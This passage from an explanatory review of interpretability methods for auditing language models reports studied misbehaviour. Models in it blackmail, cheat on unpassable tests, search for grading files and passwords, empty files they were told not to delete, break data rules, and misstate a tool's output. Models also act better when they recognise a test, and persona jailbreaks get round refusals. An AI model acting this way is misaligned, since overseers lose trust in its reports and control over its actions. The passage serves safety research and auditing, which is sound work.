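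The first component was very similar in all three models. Professional roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lay towards one end, and fanciful characters such as bards and ghosts lay towards the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 that spans all the roles, the model's default persona was only 0.03 from the professional end, but on each of the next nine components it was at least 0.27 from either end.

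Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default persona minus the average for all fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. They recommend this difference in means for other models because the first component is not guaranteed to separate the assistant from other characters.

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it replied that it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks, here prompts that try to get around a model's refusals by asking it to adopt a harmful persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded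 65 to 89 percent of the time.

The axis seems to exist before the training that turns a model into an assistant. When Lu and colleagues added it to two base models, the models' continuations more often described helpful human roles, such as therapists and consultants.

**Movement during conversations.** Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being studied stayed near the assistant end when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved away from it when the topic was emotional problems or AI consciousness. A model's position depended mostly on the latest message, whose content explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position. The content explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply.

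To test whether position matters for safety, Qwen was given a role to play in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. Its position in the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the second, explaining about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Farther away, the character also mattered. The demon role gave more harmful replies than the angel role, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

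**Activation capping.** Lu and colleagues then kept the models from moving too far from the assistant end. With *v* as the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ as a minimum reading, they replaced each activation *h* with

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Suppose *v* is (1, 0) and τ is 2. The activation (0.5, 4) has a reading of 0.5, so it becomes (2, 4), while (3, 4) is unchanged. Unlike ordinary steering, capping only changes activations whose reading is below the minimum. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of readings across all the replies they collected, which was roughly the average for the default persona. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

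This cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering the scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But Lu and colleagues picked the layers and the minimum by trying many settings on the same jailbreaks and tests, so the results may be worse on new jailbreaks and tests. They also replayed several conversations that had gone badly. In one, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it answered the same messages more cautiously. These are a few cases with simulated users. None of the models was a leading commercial system or had training in step-by-step reasoning.

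### Emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, represents emotions such as fear and calm, and whether these representations affect its behaviour. They state that such representations don't imply that the model feels anything.

They built vectors for 171 emotions as follows:

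1. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion.
2. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. For each emotion, they averaged over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
4. They computed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, enough to explain half of its variance, and projected these out of the vectors.

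Each vector therefore contrasts one emotion with all the others, and the last step removes some content unrelated to emotion. The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the reading for "terrified" was higher for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, with otherwise identical wording. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing sign of a direction that tracks a character's mood throughout a conversation.

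To test for causal effects, they steered an early version of the model through a fictional blackmail scenario. The model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, and measured how often it cheated. The table gives results for the blackmail scenario and one of the programming tasks. The steering strength was only 5 percent of the typical length of an activation.

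| Steering | Blackmail (%) | Cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |

Across seven such programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 percent with strong steering towards it. These effects are large for such small edits, and steering in the opposite direction reverses them, as we would expect if the direction matters for the behaviour.

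Whether an emotion is positive or negative doesn't determine whether steering towards it is safe. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail. Moderate anger raised it, but under extreme anger the model told the whole company about the affair instead of blackmailing anyone. Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher, so a developer who made a model calmer to prevent cheating might get more flattery.

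Steering with a vector doesn't establish what the vector represents. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the model may represent situations, such as having few options left under pressure, rather than emotions. Stories about desperate characters usually put them in such situations, so averaging over the stories would find the same direction whether the model represents the emotion or the situation. Peiris points out that steering towards "desperate" increased cheating without making the model's text sound desperate, while steering away from "calm" increased cheating and produced outbursts in capital letters. This doesn't rule out an emotion concept, since the model could represent desperation without expressing it. The distinction matters for monitoring because emotion vectors might miss a dangerous situation that people don't usually describe in emotional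 terms.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tests whether an edit's effects depend on its direction or only on its size, using open models that take both images and text. Vectors built from images of one emotion made the models more likely to name that emotion and less likely to name the others. Random vectors of the same length had small effects and didn't show this pattern.

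### Which traits have a usable direction

Anthropic says that in principle the pipeline can extract a vector for any trait, given only a definition. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, put this to a broader test with 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering, then added its vector at increasing strengths and measured the gain at the highest strength. They sorted the traits into three groups:

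- **Natural:** the model scores at least 70 without steering, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- **Steerable:** the model scores below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** the model scores below 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points, or the pipeline can't produce a usable contrast.

| Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
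|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General character (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Primary-school teaching (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Working as an agent (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| All (53) | 24 / 28 / 1 | 29 / 18 / 6 |

Adding a vector substantially strengthened only about half of the traits in Qwen3-8B and a third of those in gpt-oss-20b. Exaggeration, sycophancy and hallucination were among the easiest to increase. The natural traits were mostly ones that developers train for, such as empathy, patience and resourcefulness. A psychologist rated seven of the 17 traits in a therapist's manner as desirable, and six of those seven were natural in both models.

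A natural trait may still have a usable direction, because adding the vector can't do much to raise a score that is already 95. Subtracting the vector as well can reveal such a direction. Feng and colleagues' score for "calm" was 96.1 without steering and 96.6 with the vector added, but 54.8 with it subtracted. Zeng and colleagues didn't subtract vectors systematically, so their natural group probably includes many traits that steering could reduce.

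The intractable group may also be too large. Zeng and colleagues averaged the gain over five to seven layers, although steering usually works well at only some of them. A trait that rose by 40 points at one of five layers and did not change at the others would have an average gain of 8 and could count as intractable. But they did not test random vectors for comparison, so some of the gains might not be specific to the trait. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models tested.

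Even two usable directions may not work together. Feng and colleagues added the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" and got a model that scored high on both. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of the general character traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at the highest strength. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs. In 40 others, all pairs of steerable traits, both fell well below the levels they reached when steered separately. Some of these failures may occur because adding two vectors at full strength disturbs the activations more than adding one.

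The pipeline can fail to find a direction that exists, and "evil" is the clearest example. The trait was steerable in Qwen3-8B, but gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil replies, so there were none to average. Zeng and colleagues then used a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone else had fine-tuned to ignore ethical limits, and it did write evil replies. Adding the resulting vector to the original model raised its evil score to 61.6 at the best layer. Scores varied widely between replies, partly because the model sometimes stated in its written reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content and then changed course.

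The pipeline therefore needs only a name and a description to start, but the model must also produce examples of the trait. This is difficult for auditors, because a well-trained model is least likely to produce examples of the most harmful behaviours. They may need a less safe version of the same model to find the direction. Testing directions is also much slower than computing them. Trying every combination of layer and strength took Zeng and colleagues roughly 10 hours on one GPU for each trait.

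## The case for using both as auditing instruments

An auditor wants to know whether a model will misbehave, often without knowing what form the misbehaviour would take. The auditor can use a dictionary without first naming a trait, which the persona-vector pipeline requires. But dictionaries are incomplete, and researchers disagree about whether the latents are the model's own features.

Some researchers think a dictionary can still be worth having, because a latent is useful if it suggests a hypothesis that other tests can confirm or reject. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, defended this view in an online exchange about disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Marks was willing to grant that they do "fancy clustering" with a loose link to the model's mechanisms, but argued that if interpretability will ever be useful, a rough version should be useful already.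 The results are more disappointing for people who had hoped to prove a model safe by listing everything it represents.

### Unknown problems and known ones

If auditors know what they are looking for and have examples of it, contrastive methods and probes can use those examples directly, so auditors have little reason to expect a sparse autoencoder to do better.

An auditor can't write contrasting examples for a problem nobody has thought of. A dictionary can still produce a list of candidates, such as the latents that became more active during training, and the auditor may recognise a problem from their descriptions. A dictionary also splits the change between two versions of a model into parts that the auditor can describe and test separately, whereas subtracting one version's average activation from the other's gives a single vector that mixes all the changes together.

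Marks guessed that only about 35 percent of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding unforeseen problems. Marks thought more of it comes from known problems for which nobody can collect clean examples. For instance, a model might report what it believes or what it expects a person to believe, and the two answers could match throughout the available data. Another participant replied that such cases should be rare if researchers put as much effort into building datasets as into interpretability.

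A dictionary's success is also weaker evidence for using dictionaries if a simpler method finds the same thing. Marks concluded that if the simpler method doesn't look inside the model at all, the case for interpretability in general is weaker too.

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a problem planted in a model. They trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's replies during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others it had seen only in the documents, which suggested it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

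Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. They could also use the autoencoder to search that data, by taking a latent that was active in a suspicious reply and looking up the training documents that also activated it. This led to the documents about reward models.

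Ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, can do much the same job. Marks later listed it as a good baseline for this game and concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than expected. The game is therefore good evidence that auditors benefit from access to weights and data, but much weaker evidence that they need a dictionary. An auditor with the weights but not the data can't run such a search, so a dictionary might matter more in that case.

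### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

Comparing latents before and after fine-tuning is a more direct use of a dictionary. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this comparison to study what causes emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice in a field such as health, law or car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

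They also trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training. They then narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious replies, and measured how much each latent's average activation had increased.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.
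3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that made it most malicious, at strengths that left no more than 10 percent of replies incoherent.
4. They read the texts on which these ten were most active.

The latent with the strongest effect activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o reply like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed malicious replies in the fine-tuned models. Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm or mockery, such as satirical bad advice.

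This suggests an explanation. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and a toxic or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad car advice. Strengthening that character reduces the training loss, but the character's other habits then appear on unrelated subjects.

The latents also had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm latents produced factual errors. A single contrastive vector for "evil" would not have separated these effects.

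**Early warning.** The change in the toxic persona latent's activation separated every malicious model in the study from every harmless one. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, malicious replies appeared only once 25 to 75 percent of the data was bad, depending on the field. The latent's activation rose substantially at 5 percent, when the models still scored zero on the test for malicious replies. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and scored zero on the same test. The results are promising, but the researchers had already used malicious models to select the latent. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar problem wouldn't know which of the 2.1 million latents to watch.

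Wang and colleagues repeated the first step on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts to see how much the method depends on knowing the problem. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 that increased most. An auditor could have found them by reading 100 descriptions, but would still have needed a test for malicious replies to confirm that these latents cause them.

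Retraining repaired the damage easily, and it doesn't require a dictionary. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of malicious replies to 0.1 percent, and the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent.

Researchers could also have arrived at the persona hypothesis without a dictionary. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, by rewarding bad answers. That reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", so anyone reading it could have guessed that personas were involved. Chen and colleagues' persona vectors can also track the change, once someone has thought of the trait. Wang and colleagues reported that they made faster progress with sparse autoencoders than with simpler contrastive approaches, and said the work had made them more optimistic about dictionaries. They also called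 it a relatively easy audit because the misbehaviour was known, common and easy to grade, and the fine-tuning was brief.

### Later tests of the persona explanation

Other models show a similar pattern. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), only 7 to 27 percent of latents changed after fine-tuning, and a small fraction accounted for most of the change. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in every model, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. However, most of the latents that changed the most were unrelated to alignment and responded to things like particular tokens or the structure of a conversation. Choosing about 30 candidates per model for steering required sorting through hundreds of descriptions by hand.

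Steering a finished model doesn't prove that a persona direction matters during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes experiments by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that test this by removing such a direction throughout fine-tuning. When fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights, removing the direction cut the rate of malicious replies from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, and the model still learned the narrow coding skill. Removing a random direction of matched size left the rate at 4.4 percent. When fine-tuning could change all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, removing the persona direction cut the rate from 21.4 to 9.8 percent. So the direction matters during training, but the model can become malicious without it.

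Subtracting a fixed amount of the direction during training has the opposite effect. In one experiment it raised the rate from about 24 to about 51 percent, while a random vector lowered it. This is preventative steering in reverse, because the weights learn to compensate for the subtraction.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers test models for misbehaviour before releasing them, but a model that recognises a test might behave better than in normal use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, uses both dictionaries and contrastive vectors to investigate evaluation awareness.

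Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer partway through the training that turns it into an assistant. After checking that it worked about equally well on other versions, they compared an early version with the final one. On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the latents that had increased most were related to fakery. The researchers singled out four:

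- fake or suspicious content
- fictional content and entities
- machine-generated text
- rationalism (an online movement concerned with reasoning and AI risk) and AI safety

On one set of tests, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase can't simply reflect the model's comments about being tested. Changes on ordinary chat questions were also large, but mostly involved conversation formatting.

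To find out whether this recognition affects behaviour, the researchers steered against 14 directions. Ten were latents, including the four above. The other four were contrastive vectors, each from a single pair of prompts. One pair contrasted "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user". The table gives the results on three tests, and its last column shows the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

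| Test | Replies that mention being tested | Misconduct, no steering | Misconduct, most effective direction | Misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the first test, steering against any of the 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but many of them caused little or no misconduct. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random latents at the same strength. These reduced the mentions less and caused no misconduct, so the result isn't just an effect of disturbing the model. In longer tests, where another model plays the user, steering against the "fake or suspicious content" latent had one of the strongest effects. In one case the model trained a system on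 private data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

Other explanations are possible. A direction might combine recognition of tests with something about ethics, although neither the prompt pairs nor the latents' descriptions suggest this. Steering might also have weakened the model's reasoning in a way that steering with random latents did not.

Evidence from the model without steering is weaker. In an analysis of 1,000 replies from the early version, the four latents were only slightly better than chance at predicting misconduct in replies that did not mention a test.

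Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests had grown during training and was partly responsible for its good behaviour on them. But Anthropic still thought much of the improvement was genuine, because the early version was more sensitive to the same steering and the final version's rates of misconduct stayed at or below the older model's. It also pointed out that none of this requires strategic deception, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

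**Would a simpler method have found it?** Noticing the problem required no interpretability, because the model openly mentioned being tested in most of its replies. Anthropic also used a method called logit diff amplification, which exaggerates how the final model differs from an earlier one:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{final} + \alpha\,(\text{final} - \text{earlier})$$

Logits are a model's scores for each possible next token. If a token's logit rose from 1 to 2 during training, setting the amplification factor α to 1 raises it to 3. Mentions of being tested appeared more often and earlier in the amplified model's replies, which pointed to the same change without a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

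Interpretability was more useful for testing whether the recognition affected behaviour. But steering against a vector computed from one pair of sentences had effects comparable to steering against the latents. The dictionary was useful for finding directions that researchers might not have written a pair for, such as one for machine-generated text.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses only contrastive vectors for this test. The researchers tried four, each based on the difference between a test and a real situation or between fiction and reality. For a better control, they made the random vectors contrastive too, using pairs of neutral sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

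Only one of the four vectors clearly increased misconduct, and it came from the same pair of testing and conversation prompts as before. It made the model more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful instructions from an operator. The rate of misconduct stayed near zero with every vector on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. Steering also made no significant difference to the model's scores when it was tested for signs of hiding its knowledge of biology.

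Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

We can't infer from the reassuring near-zero rate of blackmail how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real. Steering had almost stopped the model from mentioning a test, but the researchers also used another model to describe its activations in words, and according to those descriptions it still often recognised one. Auditors could also miss an effect by trying too few vectors. Only one of four apparently similar vectors worked, and if the researchers had tried only the other three, they might have concluded that evaluation awareness had no effect.

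Comparing latents across training showed no worrying pattern this time. Some latents that fit the training's aims, such as those for uncertainty and factual accuracy, became more active. This is only mildly reassuring because dictionaries are incomplete.

In one example from the same report, latents suggested a hypothesis that turned out to be wrong, or at least incomplete. A software tool gave the model an incorrect answer, 492, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Latents for deception were active, which suggested that the model was misleading the user on purpose. The researchers then traced the computation with an attribution graph. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and this result outweighed the tool's output. The deception latents became active only after the model had written the false claim, so they may reflect the model recognising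 the discrepancy rather than planning it. Comparing the claim with the tool's output would have shown that it was false, but not why the model made it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

By April 2026, Anthropic was using latents to monitor training on a large scale. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a procedure that combines the two methods. Researchers use contrast pairs for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks to find the relevant latents in a dictionary. They then sample transcripts from training and flag those in which one of these latents reaches the top 1 percent of its usual range. Claude groups the flagged transcripts and removes those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People then review the most worrying groups.

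In one flagged transcript, the model searched its computer for files that would show how its work would be graded, and a latent for strategic manipulation was active. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a latent for guilt was active. The researchers think training on such episodes could teach a model to ignore restrictions. A program that searched the logs for suspicious commands would probably have caught the first case. The second looks like a sensible workaround in the logs, so only the latent gave a reason to examine it.

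**Destructive actions.** Early versions of the model sometimes took drastic steps without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before such a step, let the model continue under different kinds of steering, and counted how often it acted destructively. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" increased destructive actions, apparently because the model paused to think less often. Steering towards frustration or a perfectionist persona reduced them. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering towards "calm" had reduced blackmail and cheating, so an emotion vector that prevents one kind of misbehaviour can encourage another.

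Latents could also have the opposite effect from what their labels suggest. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords that nobody had given it. Adding the direction of a latent for unsafe and risky code suppressed this search, because the model more often recognised the danger and refused. Subtracting it also suppressed the search, but in that case because the model didn't consider searching. In some other cases, a moderate amount of steering increased misconduct and a larger amount reduced it. An auditor who tried only one strength in one direction could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what a latent does.

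The researchers tested the effect of evaluation awareness again by steering the model against three contrastive vectors, for recognising tests, for being monitored, and for behaving differently when observed. Neutral sentence pairs again served as controls. Misconduct rose moderately, mostly through helping users with harmful requests, but its rate stayed below those of unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Deception increased only slightly, and no reply scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Anthropic ran this test on an early version of the model, so the released version may differ.

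Latents and contrastive vectors both had gaps. A contrastive probe for recognising tests was noisy and agreed only weakly with written descriptions of the same activations. In one case, the model deleted a test file and never mentioned grading, but the descriptions suggested that it was thinking about a grader. The researchers could not find a latent for grader awareness, and suspected that their dictionary was too small to have learned one. They did not test whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour.

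Latents were of little help in explaining why some kinds of misconduct had increased during training, partly because a latent's effect on behaviour often changed as training went on. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases and commands worked better and led to examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour. Text search had also helped a great deal in the game with the hidden objective.

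Later reports include similar analyses. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.7, also in April 2026, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than it had in earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a model released in June, reports that the model has significant awareness of being tested or graded, which it doesn't always mention. Its awareness of graders increased during training but was lower in real use. Steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. The model's activations also indicated that it recognised reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

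### Proteins

Auditors of language models rarely have an independent list of what they should find, but biologists sometimes do. In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. They compared the latents with a database in which experts have marked protein features such as binding sites. Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched known biological concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons.

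Some latents were also active on proteins whose database entries lacked the matching label, which pointed to possible omissions that biologists could check. Where experts had already labelled a property in many proteins, a probe or standard sequence-pattern software might have found the same omissions. But those methods must be given a pattern to look for, and Simon and Zou also found latents that responded consistently to patterns with no label in the database.

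## Whether a dictionary's features belong to the model

The same activations can often be written as a sparse sum in more than one way, and the autoencoder's training objective, width and random starting weights all influence which way it learns. A latent therefore may not correspond to a feature that the model itself represents, although auditors usually assume that it does when they interpret it. If the scope of a "deception" latent depends on how the autoencoder was trained, the latent may miss some kinds of deception that the model represents.

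### Splitting and absorption

A small dictionary may have one latent for mathematics, while a larger one may have separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in a Gemma Scope dictionary, which has one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L".

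To measure splitting, researchers train a classifier to detect whether a word starts with a given letter, first using only the single most useful latent, then the best two, and so on. If an extra latent makes the classifier clearly better, the concept is probably split. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the usual cutoff as a rise of more than 0.03 in the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct (1 is perfect).

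Splitting does little harm on its own, because all the latents involved are easy to find and label. But the researcher's choice of width partly determines whether San Francisco has one latent or eleven, as in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Absorption, which Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to reduce, is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe detects its first letter. Instead, a latent for the various forms of "short" activates.

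This second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for an initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it is about five times as strong on this token, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues set it to zero, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell far more than when they zeroed any other latent. Zeroing it no longer had a significant effect once they had removed the S component from its direction. So the "short" latent also carries the information about the first letter, which its label doesn't mention.

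The sparsity objective explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are features at right angles, and both have strength 1 on the word "short". A dictionary with one latent for each needs two active latents on this word, with a total strength of 2. If the second latent points halfway between the two directions, it reconstructs the word perfectly on its own, at strength 1.41. This lowers both the L1 penalty and the number of active latents. Accuracy stays the same because "short" never occurs without an initial S.

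Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four synthetic features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and no choice of width or sparsity eliminated it.

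This is the clearest evidence that autoencoders impose some structure of their own. The synthetic features were sparse and each had its own direction, as the method assumes, but training still produced a different dictionary. Peng and colleagues' proof that the true dictionary is the sparsest one doesn't rule this out, because it holds only when features occur in enough combinations. Reading the texts that activate a latent most strongly wouldn't reveal that the learned dictionary differs from the true one.

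### Different runs, different dictionaries

Training a dictionary again on the same data can produce different features, which suggests that a dictionary is not simply a list of the model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on a neuron layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents were shared between runs. They also found differences between runs in three language models and with several autoencoder designs. TopK autoencoders varied more than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Patrick Leask and colleagues similarly argued that latents are unlikely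 to be the model's basic units, because they change with the size of the dictionary.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) responded to the findings about random starts by studying which latents fail to reappear and how much they matter. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different random start. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

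They then set groups of latents to zero and measured the damage. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, so they removed four times as many unstable latents, which more than made up for the difference. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely changed explained variance and made the model only slightly worse at predicting text. Removing the stable ones did much more damage, which frequency alone can't explain.

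The automatic labels for stable and unstable latents also differed. Among latents with reasonably accurate labels, "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent and 32 percent, respectively. For example, one unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tor", and one stable latent responds to reflexive pronouns.

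Unstable latents may also reflect something real that different runs represent differently. Suppose a model has several features whose directions all lie in one plane. Any two non-parallel directions in the plane are enough to describe every point in it, so different runs can learn different directions and still cover the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built such a case in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. Latents for the ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

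The unstable latents in GPT-2 showed a weaker form of this pattern. They were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and the main directions of that part in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well. But by the researchers' measure, this part still had roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, so agreement on it is much less informative than agreement on a plane would be. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic example shows how instability can arise but does not prove that all instability in real models arises this way.

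This reply weakens the objection from random starts. The latents that contribute most to the reconstruction are mostly the same across separate runs. Researchers built a dictionary from the most reproducible latents of several runs and briefly retrained it. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and scored slightly higher on automatic labelling (0.85 compared with 0.82).

Agreement between runs is still not enough to show that a latent belongs to the model. All 96 runs had the same training objective, and absorption follows from that objective, so a latent for words starting with S could have the same gap at "short" in every run. With dictionaries of the same size, 34 percent of latents were stable across runs at layer 4 of GPT-2, compared with 68 percent at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. More training increased stability only up to a point, and about 8 percent of latents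 in the main GPT-2 setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues compared their dictionary with one for a model whose weights they had shuffled. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes a similar test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and trained TopK autoencoders on the resulting models' activations. They scored each latent's automatic label by how well a language model could use it to judge whether highlighted tokens in new passages activated the latent.

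In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random transformers as for trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between the text and the activations. Scores then fell to about chance. The scoring therefore measures whether a latent responds to something consistent in the text, which can happen even if the model has learned nothing.

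In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers compute more abstract properties. In random models, latents at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few, possibly because text is already sparse (each token has its own vector, and most tokens are absent at any given position) and random layers largely preserve this structure. If so, the labels for random models accurately describe the text.

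Gerasimov and colleagues found that reproducibility distinguishes trained models from random ones much better than automatic labelling does. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but labelling scores could still be high. This is good evidence that the stable latents of a trained model depend on what the model has learned. An autoencoder that only imposed its own structure, or only picked up the statistics of the text, should have found about as many stable latents in the random model.

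### Recovering features that researchers planted

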